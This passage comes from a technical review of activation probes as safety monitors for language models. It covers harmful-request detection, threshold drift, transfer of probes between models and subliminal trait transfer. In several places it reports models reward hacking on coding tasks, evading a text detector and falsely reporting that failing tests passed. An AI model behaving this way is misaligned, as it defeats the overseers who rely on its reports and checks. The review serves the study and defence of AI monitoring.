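A high AUROC can also come from the wording of the test cases. A text-only baseline, which receives the words but not the activations, checks for this. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's score does not show that the activations contributed anything beyond vocabulary.

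In the experiments where Wang and colleagues' probes were almost perfectly accurate on held-out prompts, a naive Bayes classifier that counts words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%. These datasets are therefore too easy to show that a probe detects harmfulness. On XSTest, where harmful and benign prompts contain the same alarming words, Tsatsos's probes clearly outperformed classification from the text alone.

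Wang and colleagues also edited harmful prompts to make their content harmless while keeping their form, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts labelled only 8% to 37% of the edited ones as benign. When GPT-4o paraphrased the edited prompts to change their form as well, the share rose to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes rely on instructional phrasing as well as trigger words.

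The first result is strong evidence that the probes react to form. The recovery after paraphrasing is harder to interpret because every paraphrased prompt was benign. A probe that labels anything unfamiliar as benign would also do well on them, and these probes had missed most of the harmful prompts in unfamiliar datasets. A test with paraphrased harmful prompts would distinguish between the two explanations.

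When asked about harm directly, with a suitable question, three of the same models classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts correctly, including those in HarmBench. This fits the view that the information is available and the probes failed to identify it. It doesn't prove it, because the question changes the activations, and the model may work out the answer only when asked.

Text-only detectors also have weaknesses. *hacktrace* (2026) studies reward hacking in generated code, where a model gets a high score by cheating instead of solving the problem. It reports that a model evaded a text detector, and warns that using any monitor as a training signal can teach a model to hide the behaviour.

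### Probes for Gemini in realistic use

Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with a much stronger text-only baseline, a language model that reads the whole prompt. Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard to detect because legitimate security work uses much of the same language. Most of the probes were trained on short prompts and synthetic multi-turn conversations. The tests also included prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, most of them code, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

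The table gives error rates in per cent. The "window" probe computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest. Kramár and colleagues selected this probe for further tests.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
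| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 14.2 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
| Window probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

Averaging fails on long prompts because it dilutes the scores of harmful tokens. If 100 harmful tokens each score 10 points above the rest, they raise the average over 900,000 tokens by about 0.001. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but then any one of the 900,000 tokens in a harmless prompt can cause a false alarm, which explains the false alarms in the second row. The window probe is a compromise between the two. It was trained only on short prompts but worked on long ones, which suggests that the activations were still informative and that pooling had caused most of the failure.

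Even with better pooling, the window probe missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and more than 40% of the rewritten ones, each about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. Its overall error, a weighted average that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash. Kramár and colleagues also tested a combined system that sent Flash only the cases in which a probe's result was uncertain. This system had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide.

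### Directions built from invented examples

Another approach builds the representation from examples largely unrelated to any one dataset. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) asked Llama 3.2-3B to answer ten questions as eight deceptive characters (such as a spin doctor), seven honest ones (such as a whistleblower), and the default assistant. They averaged each character's activations and computed the principal components of these averages. The first component separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones, with the default assistant near the honest group.

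They then described each test case by its position on the first three components and trained probes on these three numbers. They used five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, training on one and testing on another. For most pairs, these probes did better than probes on the full activations, with the largest gains where transfer had been weak. Some results got worse when the training and test cases came from the same dataset. That loss is reasonable, since a probe can no longer use the peculiarities of its training set. A similar pattern appeared in an 8-billion-parameter model.

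Part of the gain might come from using fewer coordinates. The training sets contained between 84 and 599 cases, so a probe on thousands of coordinates can easily overfit. Mahadik and Skapars therefore also tested random components and the datasets' own principal components. They compared persona probes only with other probes, so their results don't show how a text-only classifier would do on the same pairs.

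Several groups have tried the same strategy for reward hacking. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) builds a "shortcut" direction from pairs of sentences unrelated to code and uses it to study cheating on coding tasks. The direction classified all 20 held-out pairs correctly, but these were the same kind of sentences, so the test doesn't measure transfer to code. With only 20 pairs, the true accuracy even on such sentences could still be about 86%.

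*U-Space* (2026) provides a closer test. It uses 100 matched pairs of honest and cheating responses that cover 33 methods of cheating, from padded lists to sentences addressed to the judge. The resulting direction separated the two kinds of response in three models, even for methods absent from the data used to build it. It did worst on cheating that reads like ordinary text, such as plausible but invented citations. The paper includes response length as a baseline, which is sensible because padding makes a response longer.

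*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,774 short stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano or repairing a leak, that go well or badly. None of the stories are examples of cheating. The difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of story is a direction that the paper calls task badness. The researchers measured activations along this direction while Qwen3.6-27B worked on coding problems with contradictory tests, which a model can pass only by cheating.

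In runs that ended in cheating, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the size of the activations over the ten turns before the first cheat. In the other runs it rose by 0.2 percentage points. The size of the rise separated 48 cheating runs from 48 honest ones with an AUROC of 0.77. However, this calculation compares the turns just before the cheat with earlier ones, so it requires the time of the cheat, which a live monitor doesn't have.

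The direction also measures a circumstance that makes cheating more likely, rather than cheating itself. In GPT-OSS-20B, it separated cheating runs from honest successes but not from honest failures. Subtracting the direction from Qwen's activations reduced cheating on one problem from 97% to 39%, which suggests the direction influences cheating. Subtracting twice as much stopped the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed.

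No fixed level of task badness would work as an alarm. In Qwen, 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which the other runs cheated.

### When the ranking transfers but the threshold does not

A probe can rank cases equally well in two settings and still need a different threshold in each. Suppose a new topic or format adds the same vector v to every activation vector. Every score w·x + b then changes by w·v. The order of the cases, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same, but a different share of cases exceeds the old threshold.

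This matters most when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. Scores are normally distributed with variance 1, and their mean is 0 for benign requests and 3 for harmful ones, so the AUROC is 0.983. The developer sets the threshold at 2.33, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Scores in the new setting | AUROC | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
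|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.983 | 75 | 999 | 7% |
| All higher by 1 | 0.983 | 95 | about 9,200 | 1% |
| All lower by 1 | 0.983 | 37 | 44 | 46% |

Even in the first row, only one alarm in 14 is correct. After an upward shift, reviewers face nine times as many false alarms. A downward shift could be more dangerous because it is harder to notice. The probe raises fewer alarms, and a larger share of them are correct, but it misses 63% of harmful requests instead of 25%.

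*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found this pattern in a small language model. It trained probes to detect compliance in each of 20 domains and tested them in all the others. The average AUROC was 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 across domains. A threshold set for 5% false alarms in one domain gave a median false alarm rate of 7% in the others, but the rate was at least 26% in the worst 5% of domain pairs. The paper concludes that the direction transfers but the threshold has to be set again for each domain.

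Text-only detectors have the same problem. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold on text similarity produced no false alarms in 192 calibration cases for either of two models. On new kinds of legitimate task, the same rule flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. For the first model, the stricter threshold had also cut detections of real problems from 11 of 19 to 1. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) proposes comparing the intended and actual false-alarm rates on a separate set of benign cases, as well as measuring the ranking.

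Accuracy at a fixed threshold can't distinguish a shift in a probe's scores from a failure to rank harmful prompts above benign ones. The Gemma probe that detected none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench flagged 10% of the benign prompts in another dataset, Dolly. Its AUROC on the combined data could therefore be anything up to 0.90. Wang and colleagues' results show that the monitors failed as deployed, but not how much a new threshold would have improved them.

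Sometimes a new threshold isn't enough to make a probe accurate on a new task. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested five probes that had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on a broad contrast between risky and safe cases. Their AUROCs fell to 0.70–0.86 on closely matched pairs. Even with new thresholds set using labels from those pairs, the probes had error rates of 23% to 33%.

### Which remedies need target data

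A developer can often correct the false-alarm rate without labels. If nearly all traffic is benign, the developer can set the threshold to flag 1% of the new traffic. In the example with scores higher by 1, this would return the counts to about 74 detections and 925 false alarms. It would not work well during a large wave of attacks, because the attacks would push up the threshold.

| Remedy | Target data required |
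|---|---|
| Choosing components by their performance on the target | Labelled cases of both kinds |
| Training on the new kind of input | Labelled cases of both kinds |
| Resetting the threshold to limit false alarms | Unlabelled traffic, if harmful cases are rare |
| Choosing components by their descriptions | None |
| Persona coordinates | None |
| Changing how the probe pools tokens | None for training, but the developer must know how inputs will change |

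The methods that require no target data rely on assumptions instead. Selection by description assumes that a language model can recognise signs of deception that hold in other settings. Using persona coordinates assumes that a model's activations are similar when it plays a liar and when it deceives a user. Using a probe that looks for the most suspicious passage assumes that the harm is concentrated in one passage, which is false for an attack spread over many harmless-looking steps.

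Training on labelled target cases can also take a lot of compute. When Kramár and colleagues included long prompts, training took 22 times as much compute, and the window probe did nearly as well when trained without them.

Some experiments also use information about new tasks in less obvious ways. Yoo and Skapars chose layer 15 because it had given the best transfer between domains in an earlier study. Kramár and colleagues selected the window probe partly for its performance on the test sets. A developer facing a new task would not have the same guidance, though neither choice invalidates the comparisons.

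Checking whether a remedy worked requires labeled target data, but less than training a new probe does. With 20 positive and 20 negative target cases, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.8 is about 0.07. That would usually be enough to distinguish an AUROC of 0.88, which the description-based probe scored on Insider Trading Report, from the 0.66 it scored on Sandbagging.

For deception, even 20 reliable labels can be hard to get. *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they supposedly contradict. It also finds label errors in the Harm Pressure test setting, which appears to be related to one of Mahadik and Skapars's deception datasets. If a model believes a false statement it makes, a probe that classifies the statement as honest is correct, but the test counts it as a missed lie.

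## Carrying concepts, probes and traits to another model

When a developer replaces a model, a safety probe trained on the old model may not detect the same property in the new one. Reusing the probe requires the two models to have more in common than good performance on the same tasks.

### Concepts that another model must contain

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be certain that another has a counterpart to one of its own concepts. Their agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same two observable things, X1 and X2. Each uses an unobserved variable, or latent, to explain how X1 and X2 are related. Alice's latent, A, may look nothing like Bob's latent, B.

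The paper makes two assumptions about the agents:

1. Agreement on observables: both agents assign the same probability to every combination of X1 and X2.
2. Mediation: X1 and X2 are independent given A, and also given B. Each latent therefore accounts for everything that the observables have in common.

Alice's latent also satisfies redundancy if each observable alone determines it, so that A = f₁(X1) = f₂(X2) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

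Temperature is an approximate example. Let X1 and X2 be the detailed states of two well-separated portions of gas in a sealed container at equilibrium. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from either portion alone, which gives redundancy. Once we know the temperature, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion provide almost no information about those in the other, which gives mediation.

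Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent B that satisfies mediation determines any latent A that satisfies redundancy. In the case of two observables, X1 and X2 are independent for any fixed value of B, so f₁(X1) and f₂(X2) are independent too. Both equal A, so A is independent of itself and must be constant for each value of B. A is therefore a function of B. Any model that explains why the two portions of gas are correlated must contain their temperature in some form, even if none of its variables has that name.

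They also prove the converse, that Alice can guarantee that A is a function of B, whatever latent Bob uses, only if A is natural. Bob could use X1 as his latent, because X1 and X2 are independent given X1, and he could use X2 for the same reason. If A is a function of every latent Bob might use, it must therefore be a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Both results also hold approximately. If each observable determines A to within ε bits and mediation by B holds to within δ bits, then B leaves at most δ + 2ε bits of uncertainty about A. For example, suppose Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, then 1,000 more, and initially considers every possible bias equally likely. A is whether most of the first 1,000 flips come up heads, and B is the coin's bias. The second batch predicts A to within 0.058 bits on average, and the two batches are independent given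 the bias, so the bias determines A to within about 0.12 bits.

### Mediation compared with sufficiency

If X1 is an input X and X2 is its answer Y, a representation R(X) mediates between them exactly when X and Y are independent given R(X), which is also the definition of a sufficient representation. Redundancy is a further condition, which requires that Y alone determine R(X).

Suppose the answer is a reviewer's verdict on whether a request is harmful. If the text always determines the verdict, the probability of harm p(X) is 0 or 1 and equals the verdict, so p(X) is a natural latent. If reviewers sometimes disagree, p(X) might be 0.3 for one request and 0.8 for another. It can't be recovered from a single verdict, so it is no longer a natural latent. Two models with sufficient representations of the request would still both contain p(X), because it is a function of every such representation.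 Alice's guarantee also needs redundancy because Bob's latent does not have to be a function of the input and could be the verdict itself.

### Limits of the guarantee

Alice and Bob may disagree about other things, but they must agree about the observables X1 and X2. This is a strong premise. Two language models with different training data assign different probabilities to most texts, and developers fine-tune a successor so that it will answer differently.

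The agreement also applies to only one distribution. In the monitor's source data, real harm and alarming wording always coincide, so each is a function of the other. One model could track harm and another wording, and the translation between them would be perfect on that data but fail on benign requests in alarming words.

A natural latent may not exist. Suppose X1 and X2 are yes-or-no variables that agree 90% of the time, and all four combinations occur. If A = f₁(X1) = f₂(X2), then A cannot change when only one of the variables changes, so it is constant. But X1 and X2 are not independent given a constant, so mediation fails. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some quantity that X1 and X2 each determine accounts for all the dependence between them.

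Some safety concepts look unpromising by this standard. When harm comes from a sequence of tool actions, no single action determines whether harm is present, so the concept of harm is not redundant across actions. The concept might still be natural over another pair of observables, such as the full record of actions and the damage that follows.

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that some function maps B to A. That function may be too complicated for a linear probe.

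### Evidence that networks converge

Wentworth and Lorell believe that shared concepts are common in practice, and cite evidence from neural networks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the best-known version of this claim in 2024. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that the representations in neural networks are converging on a common statistical model of reality.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual measures of similarity can give higher scores to deeper or wider networks simply because of their size. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores that random permutations produce by chance, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Networks for different types of data still agreed significantly on which inputs are close neighbours, but not on the distances between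 them.

A linear probe that works on one network may have no linear counterpart on another, even if each input has the same nearest neighbours in both. For example, if one network arranges inputs along a straight line and another arranges them in the same order along a spiral, every input can keep its nearest neighbours. A threshold can cut the straight line in half, but no linear boundary separates the same two halves on the spiral, because the outer half surrounds the inner half.

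In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested for a linear correspondence between models of different sizes in the same family. They learned an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) from one model's activations at a given layer to the other's, then used it to start each computation in one model and finish it in the other. With GPT-2 small feeding into GPT-2 medium, the next-token prediction loss was 3.08, almost the same as the small model alone (3.07) but worse than the medium one (2.77). With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model feeding into a 9-billion-parameter one, the loss was 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

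### Reusing a probe on a successor

A successor trained from the same base model is the easiest case, because its activations have the same number of coordinates, and those coordinates start out with the same meanings. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each. One was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on text written by a stronger model (distillation). The other was the instruction-tuned chat model from the base model's own developer.

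The table shows how the AUROC on XSTest changed and how the safety direction rotated. This direction runs from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones.

| Base model | AUROC on base | Change, distilled | Rotation, distilled | Change, instruction-tuned | Rotation, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 35° | −0.006 | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35° | +0.017 | 24° |
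| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31° | +0.027 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 31° | +0.006 | 17° |

The probes worked about as well on the successors as on the base models, although the safety direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. On OR-Bench, which was not used in training, the changes in AUROC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. A modest loss is still possible for some models. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval on XSTest includes losses of up to 0.045, and Tsatsos notes that these intervals are too narrow because the test rounds shared training data.

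Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety. Tsatsos built 38 other directions in the same way from labels unrelated to harm, such as whether a prompt began with "How". These rotated by about as much as the safety direction, and the direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family.

Some successor models differ so little from their base models that they barely test whether a probe still works. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested models trained only with reinforcement learning after the base stage. Their activations were almost identical to the base models', and the probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002. The main test also gave the instruction-tuned models raw prompts rather than the chat format of users' requests, so a deployed chat model might differ more from its base.

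### Why a rotation need not reduce accuracy

A probe's score depends only on the component of the activations along its weight vector w. If the successor model moves the two classes apart in a direction perpendicular to w, the safety direction rotates but the probe's scores do not change.

For example, suppose the activations have two coordinates and each class has variance 1 in both. In the base model, the class averages differ by (2, 0), and the probe reads only the first coordinate. Its AUROC is 0.92. In the successor, the averages differ by (2, 1.2), so the safety direction has rotated by 31 degrees. The averages still differ by 2 in the first coordinate, so the old probe's AUROC is still 0.92, even though it now captures only 86% of the available separation. A new probe that also used the second coordinate would reach 0.95.

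The probe does lose accuracy if the difference rotates without growing. A difference of length 2 that rotates by 31 degrees becomes about (1.71, 1.03), and the old probe's AUROC falls to 0.89. Whether or not the difference grows, the old probe captures a fraction cos θ of the successor's separation, where θ is the angle of rotation.

Tsatsos's results are closer to the case in which the difference grows. A probe trained on the successor always scored higher than the base probe on the base model, by 0.003 to 0.052. On the distilled models, the base probes captured 88% to 98% of the separation that the newly trained probes achieved, while cos θ predicts 82% to 86%. Three of the four intervals include the predicted value, so the excess may be chance. Either way, the angle between two models' directions is a poor guide to whether a probe will transfer, and it is better to test the probe directly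 on the new model.

### A transferred probe keeps its errors

The probes' false alarm rate on benign OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful rose from 29–42% on the base models to 38–68% on the distilled ones. A successor that preserves the representation of harm will probably also preserve the representation of alarming wording. A probe that gives weight to both will make the same mistakes on the new model.

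The increase in false alarms probably has a different cause, an upward shift in the scores relative to the threshold. The AUROC on OR-Bench hardly changed, so the probes ranked harmful and benign prompts about as well as before. A developer who reuses a probe therefore needs to recheck the threshold and test the probe on the kinds of benign request that the original probe got wrong.

Sharing a base model doesn't always preserve features this well. Tsatsos cites Kissane and colleagues, who learned dictionaries of interpretable features from base models and applied them to the corresponding chat models. The dictionaries transferred almost perfectly for Mistral-7B but poorly for an early 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

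Transfer to a different base model is harder. Tsatsos reports that Anthropic's directions for detecting sleeper agents did not carry over to other base models. There is no reason to expect the coordinates of unrelated models to match. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, so it cannot be applied to a model with 5,120 coordinates without a translation between the two spaces.

### Two rules for translating directions

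Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, translate between models with a linear map. They run the same neutral texts through models A and B, record the activations h_A and h_B, and fit

h_B ≈ M·h_A + b.

They also fit a separate map in the other direction, h_A ≈ N·h_B + c. Neither requires labels for the concept of interest.

A steering direction δ is a change in model A's activations h_A. Adding it changes the mapped activations from M·h_A + b to M·(h_A + δ) + b, so the steering direction for model B is M·δ.

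A probe is a rule for computing a score, so it has to be translated differently. Replacing h_A by its approximation in terms of h_B gives

w·h_A ≈ w·(N·h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c.

The probe for model B is therefore Nᵀw. The constant w·c shifts every score equally, so it affects the threshold but not the AUROC.

The two rules can give very different results. Suppose model B stores A's first feature at twice the strength and its second at half the strength. A steering direction of (1, 1) in A becomes (2, 0.5) in B, while a probe with weights (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 2). A developer who used the steering rule for the probe would get a score that gives the first feature sixteen times as much weight as the second, although the original probe weighted them equally. The rules agree only if the map preserves lengths and angles, as a rotation does.

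### Probes and steering directions within a family

Chen and colleagues applied these rules to models of different sizes in the same family. On average over eight classification datasets, a probe trained on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters was about as accurate on the 160-million-parameter model as a probe trained on that larger model.

Steering was less reliable. One test used directions from a model of a different size to try to make Gemma models answer in another language without being asked. The directions worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, with better results for more common languages. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

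How well a feature transfers also depends on its type. For the GPT-2 pair, Chen and colleagues rewrote sentences to change the content but keep the structure. Features that responded to every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features that depended on the content tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Harm and deception depend on content, so successfully transferring one such concept is weak evidence that another will transfer.

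### Probes and steering directions across families

Sadeghi and Becker tested directions for two concepts, the truth of an answer and whether a review is positive, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The three models form six ordered pairs, so the two concepts give twelve cases.

Within each model, probing and steering worked best with different directions. A good probe gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference between the class averages. In Gemma, that difference was a poor probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truth and 0.63 for sentiment, but it steered the model effectively.

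In each case, they compared the transferred direction with the target model's own. They set the steering strength so that it changed the model's predictions on neutral text by a fixed amount, then measured how far steering moved the model towards true answers or positive words.

| How probes are measured | Share kept by probes | Share kept by steering | Cases in which probes kept more |
|---|---|---|---|
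| AUROC above chance | 81–91% | 44–93% | 11 of 12 |
| Separation between the classes | 65–79% | 44–93% | 9 of 12 |

The two measures differ because AUROC has a ceiling. If the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, a transferred probe that loses a third of the separation still has an AUROC of about 0.90, which is 84% of the original's advantage over chance. This ceiling explains part of the apparent superiority of probes.

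Sadeghi and Becker had also set criteria in advance, counting 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak. By these criteria, the probe transferred but the steering direction did not in one of the twelve cases, both transferred in two, and the other nine were inconclusive. The cases involve only three models, so they are far from independent. The results support the claim that probes can transfer between model families, but only suggest that they transfer better than steering directions.

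The probes' success is still notable because the maps explained only 13% to 47% of the variation in activations on the texts used to test the concepts, compared with 48% to 70% on neutral text. A probe uses only one direction, so it can still work when the map loses most of the others. A better map might improve the steering results.

The distinction matters, because using the wrong rule gave worse results. Probes that Sadeghi and Becker translated into Gemma with the steering rule kept at most 17% of their advantage over chance. For steering, the steering rule had a stronger effect than the probe rule in all twelve cases. As with successors, the angle between directions was a poor guide to their effect. The sentiment directions carried into Gemma were nearly perpendicular to Gemma's own direction, or pointed slightly away from it, yet they had 70% and 72% of its effect.

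A developer could use this method to make a first version of an old monitor for a new model before collecting new labels. The tests did not cover deception or harmful requests, though, and the developer would still have to set a new threshold.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pass on its dispositions, including ones that developers did not intend to transfer, to another model that shares its base model. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their main experiment, a teacher model with a preference, such as a love of owls, wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any output that referred to the preference and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student then named owls more often when asked about its favourite animal.

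*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) recounts that Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different initial weights. Shuffling the numbers across all of the teacher's responses sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, which suggests that the signal was mostly in the sequences rather than in individual numbers with hidden associations.

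Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for the role of shared weights. In a simplified version, the student starts from weights θ, and the teacher has weights θ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that produced the preference. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, on whatever inputs the student will train on. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference, with step size η, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The component of this change along Δ is proportional to

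Δ·(ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any inputs therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them. If the student starts from different weights, its matrix J is different and the argument fails.

This does not prove that the preference will transfer, because the step may be tiny or may affect parts of Δ that have little to do with owls. Language-model students also usually learn from sampled text, which contains much less information than the teacher's full outputs.

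### A steering direction hidden in the data

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a more specific explanation. They created teachers by adding an instruction such as "You love cats" to the prompt of a Qwen or Gemma model, and measured the average change this caused in the model's activations. A student trained on numbers from the teacher gradually acquired a similar change. In students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the cosine similarity with the prompted teacher's change stayed at about 0.1.

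Interventions suggest that this direction helps cause the preference to transfer. When Blank and colleagues removed it from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the direction to a model without the instruction, that model's numbers transmitted the preference. Undoing the student's change along the learned direction removed more than half of the effect.

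Adding a steering direction that makes a model talk more about cats also has side effects, such as slightly changing the numbers it writes. A student with the same base model can imitate those numbers by learning the direction, and it then picks up the preference for cats too. In a different model, the direction for cats has different side effects, so training on the same numbers doesn't teach that direction. Consistent with this, steering OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written with the same trait.

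The explanation also predicts which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, the preferences that steering could produce in Qwen tended to be the ones students learned, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Students learned none of the four preferences that steering failed to produce.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) raises the question of whether a student that names owls after learning from an owl-loving teacher has acquired the preference or simply mentions owls more readily. Most experiments cannot distinguish the two. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often also become more likely to express traits related to the original one, and that these traits form clear clusters.

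The transfer of a skill is easier to interpret than the transfer of a preference. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a Qwen3.6 teacher to count letters with 97.6% accuracy, then trained a copy of the original model on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The copy got better at counting letters but remained far below the teacher. A control trained on the original model's answers stayed at the original accuracy of 26.6%. A student from a different model family, Nemotron, gained almost nothing, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for its control.

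### When the trait appears

Subliminal learning can depend heavily on the details of training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied students trained with LoRA, which adds a small adjustment to a model's weights instead of changing all of them freely. The effect was strongest at intermediate values of the adjustment's rank, which controls how flexible it is, and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

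It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. For rank 32, the table shows the percentage of answers in which students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt | Tested with empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4 | 19.9 | 12.9 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7 | 95.7 | 13.0 |
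| Empty | 2.3 | 18.8 | 16.0 |

The preference is strong only when a named prompt is the same in training and testing. In each column, the results for the other prompts are similar, so they probably reflect how often the model mentions wolves under that test prompt anyway. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is fragile, which makes it an unreliable way to transmit a trait. But the fragility is also a problem for developers checking a model, because a test with one system prompt could miss a trait that is strong under another.

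The title of Blank and colleagues' paper overgeneralizes. Tang and colleagues found subliminal learning in a small Pythia model even when they trained all its weights. They also produced it with plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had found ineffective, but they had to use a much higher learning rate.

### Traits that cross between different models

Tang and colleagues also tested whether a shared starting point is necessary. They compared pairs of models that differed in their initial weights, training data, size or architecture. For each pair, they trained many students on the teacher's numbers and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's favourite animal than every control student. The table gives the share of students that did, and the median increase in the probability of that animal among them.

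| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different training data | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
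| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

In every condition, transfer occurred more often than chance would explain, so shared initial weights are not necessary. Among Pythia models with different data orders, sharing initial weights raised the median increase from 0.8 to 6.0 points, but among OLMo models with different training data, it made no such difference. In both families, transfer was much stronger when teacher and student were the same model. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required long training that made the students worse at predicting text, which a developer would normally avoid.

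This may be partly because some of the signal is simpler than earlier work suggested. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at random, matching the frequencies of the first numbers in its responses. These produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Frequencies don't depend on the order of the numbers, so this signal differs from the one that shuffling destroyed in GPT-4.1 nano.

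The results were different when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, a common way to train a smaller model from a larger one. The students generated the training text themselves, with any mention of bears removed. A preference for bears still transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from different families. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student picked up more of the preference from the different model than from a teacher made from the student's own base model.

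The teacher's probabilities include those for words such as "bear", so they can reveal the preference directly even when the word never appears in the text. The transfer therefore does not mean that the models shared a hidden representation of the preference. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the comparison eliminated almost all of the transfer from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one. Some transfer remained when the teacher and student were the same model.

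## Trained behaviour when the task changes

The last premise of the argument is that the deployed model has the right representation and acts on it. Developers often train dispositions, such as refusing to help with attacks, on short conversations and then rely on them when the model works for hours as an agent.

### Representing a norm and acting on it

A norm is a rule about conduct, such as "do not harm people who have nothing to do with the task". Researchers can look for a norm in a model by probing its activations, asking it whether an action would be wrong, or giving it an opportunity to break the norm and observing what it does. These methods can give different results.

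The gap between judgement and action is the share of situations in which a model labels an action wrong when asked about it but takes that action during the task. If the model labels the action wrong in 90% of situations and takes it in 60%, the gap is at least 50%, because the two shares add up to 150%, which exceeds 100% by 50%.

Training on one kind of task can easily leave such a gap. Suppose a model carries out a step whenever the score

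1 + 2p − 2h

is positive. Here h is 1 if the step is harmful, and p is 1 if it brings the model closer to finishing a long task. In chat there is no long task, so p is always 0. The model helps with harmless requests (score 1) and refuses harmful ones (score −1). In agentic work, a harmful step that makes progress also scores 1, so the model takes it. The model represents the harm in both settings, and the harm lowers the score by the same amount. But the chat data put no limit on the weight of p, just as the monitor's source data said nothing about harm spread over tool actions.

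### From chat to agentic work

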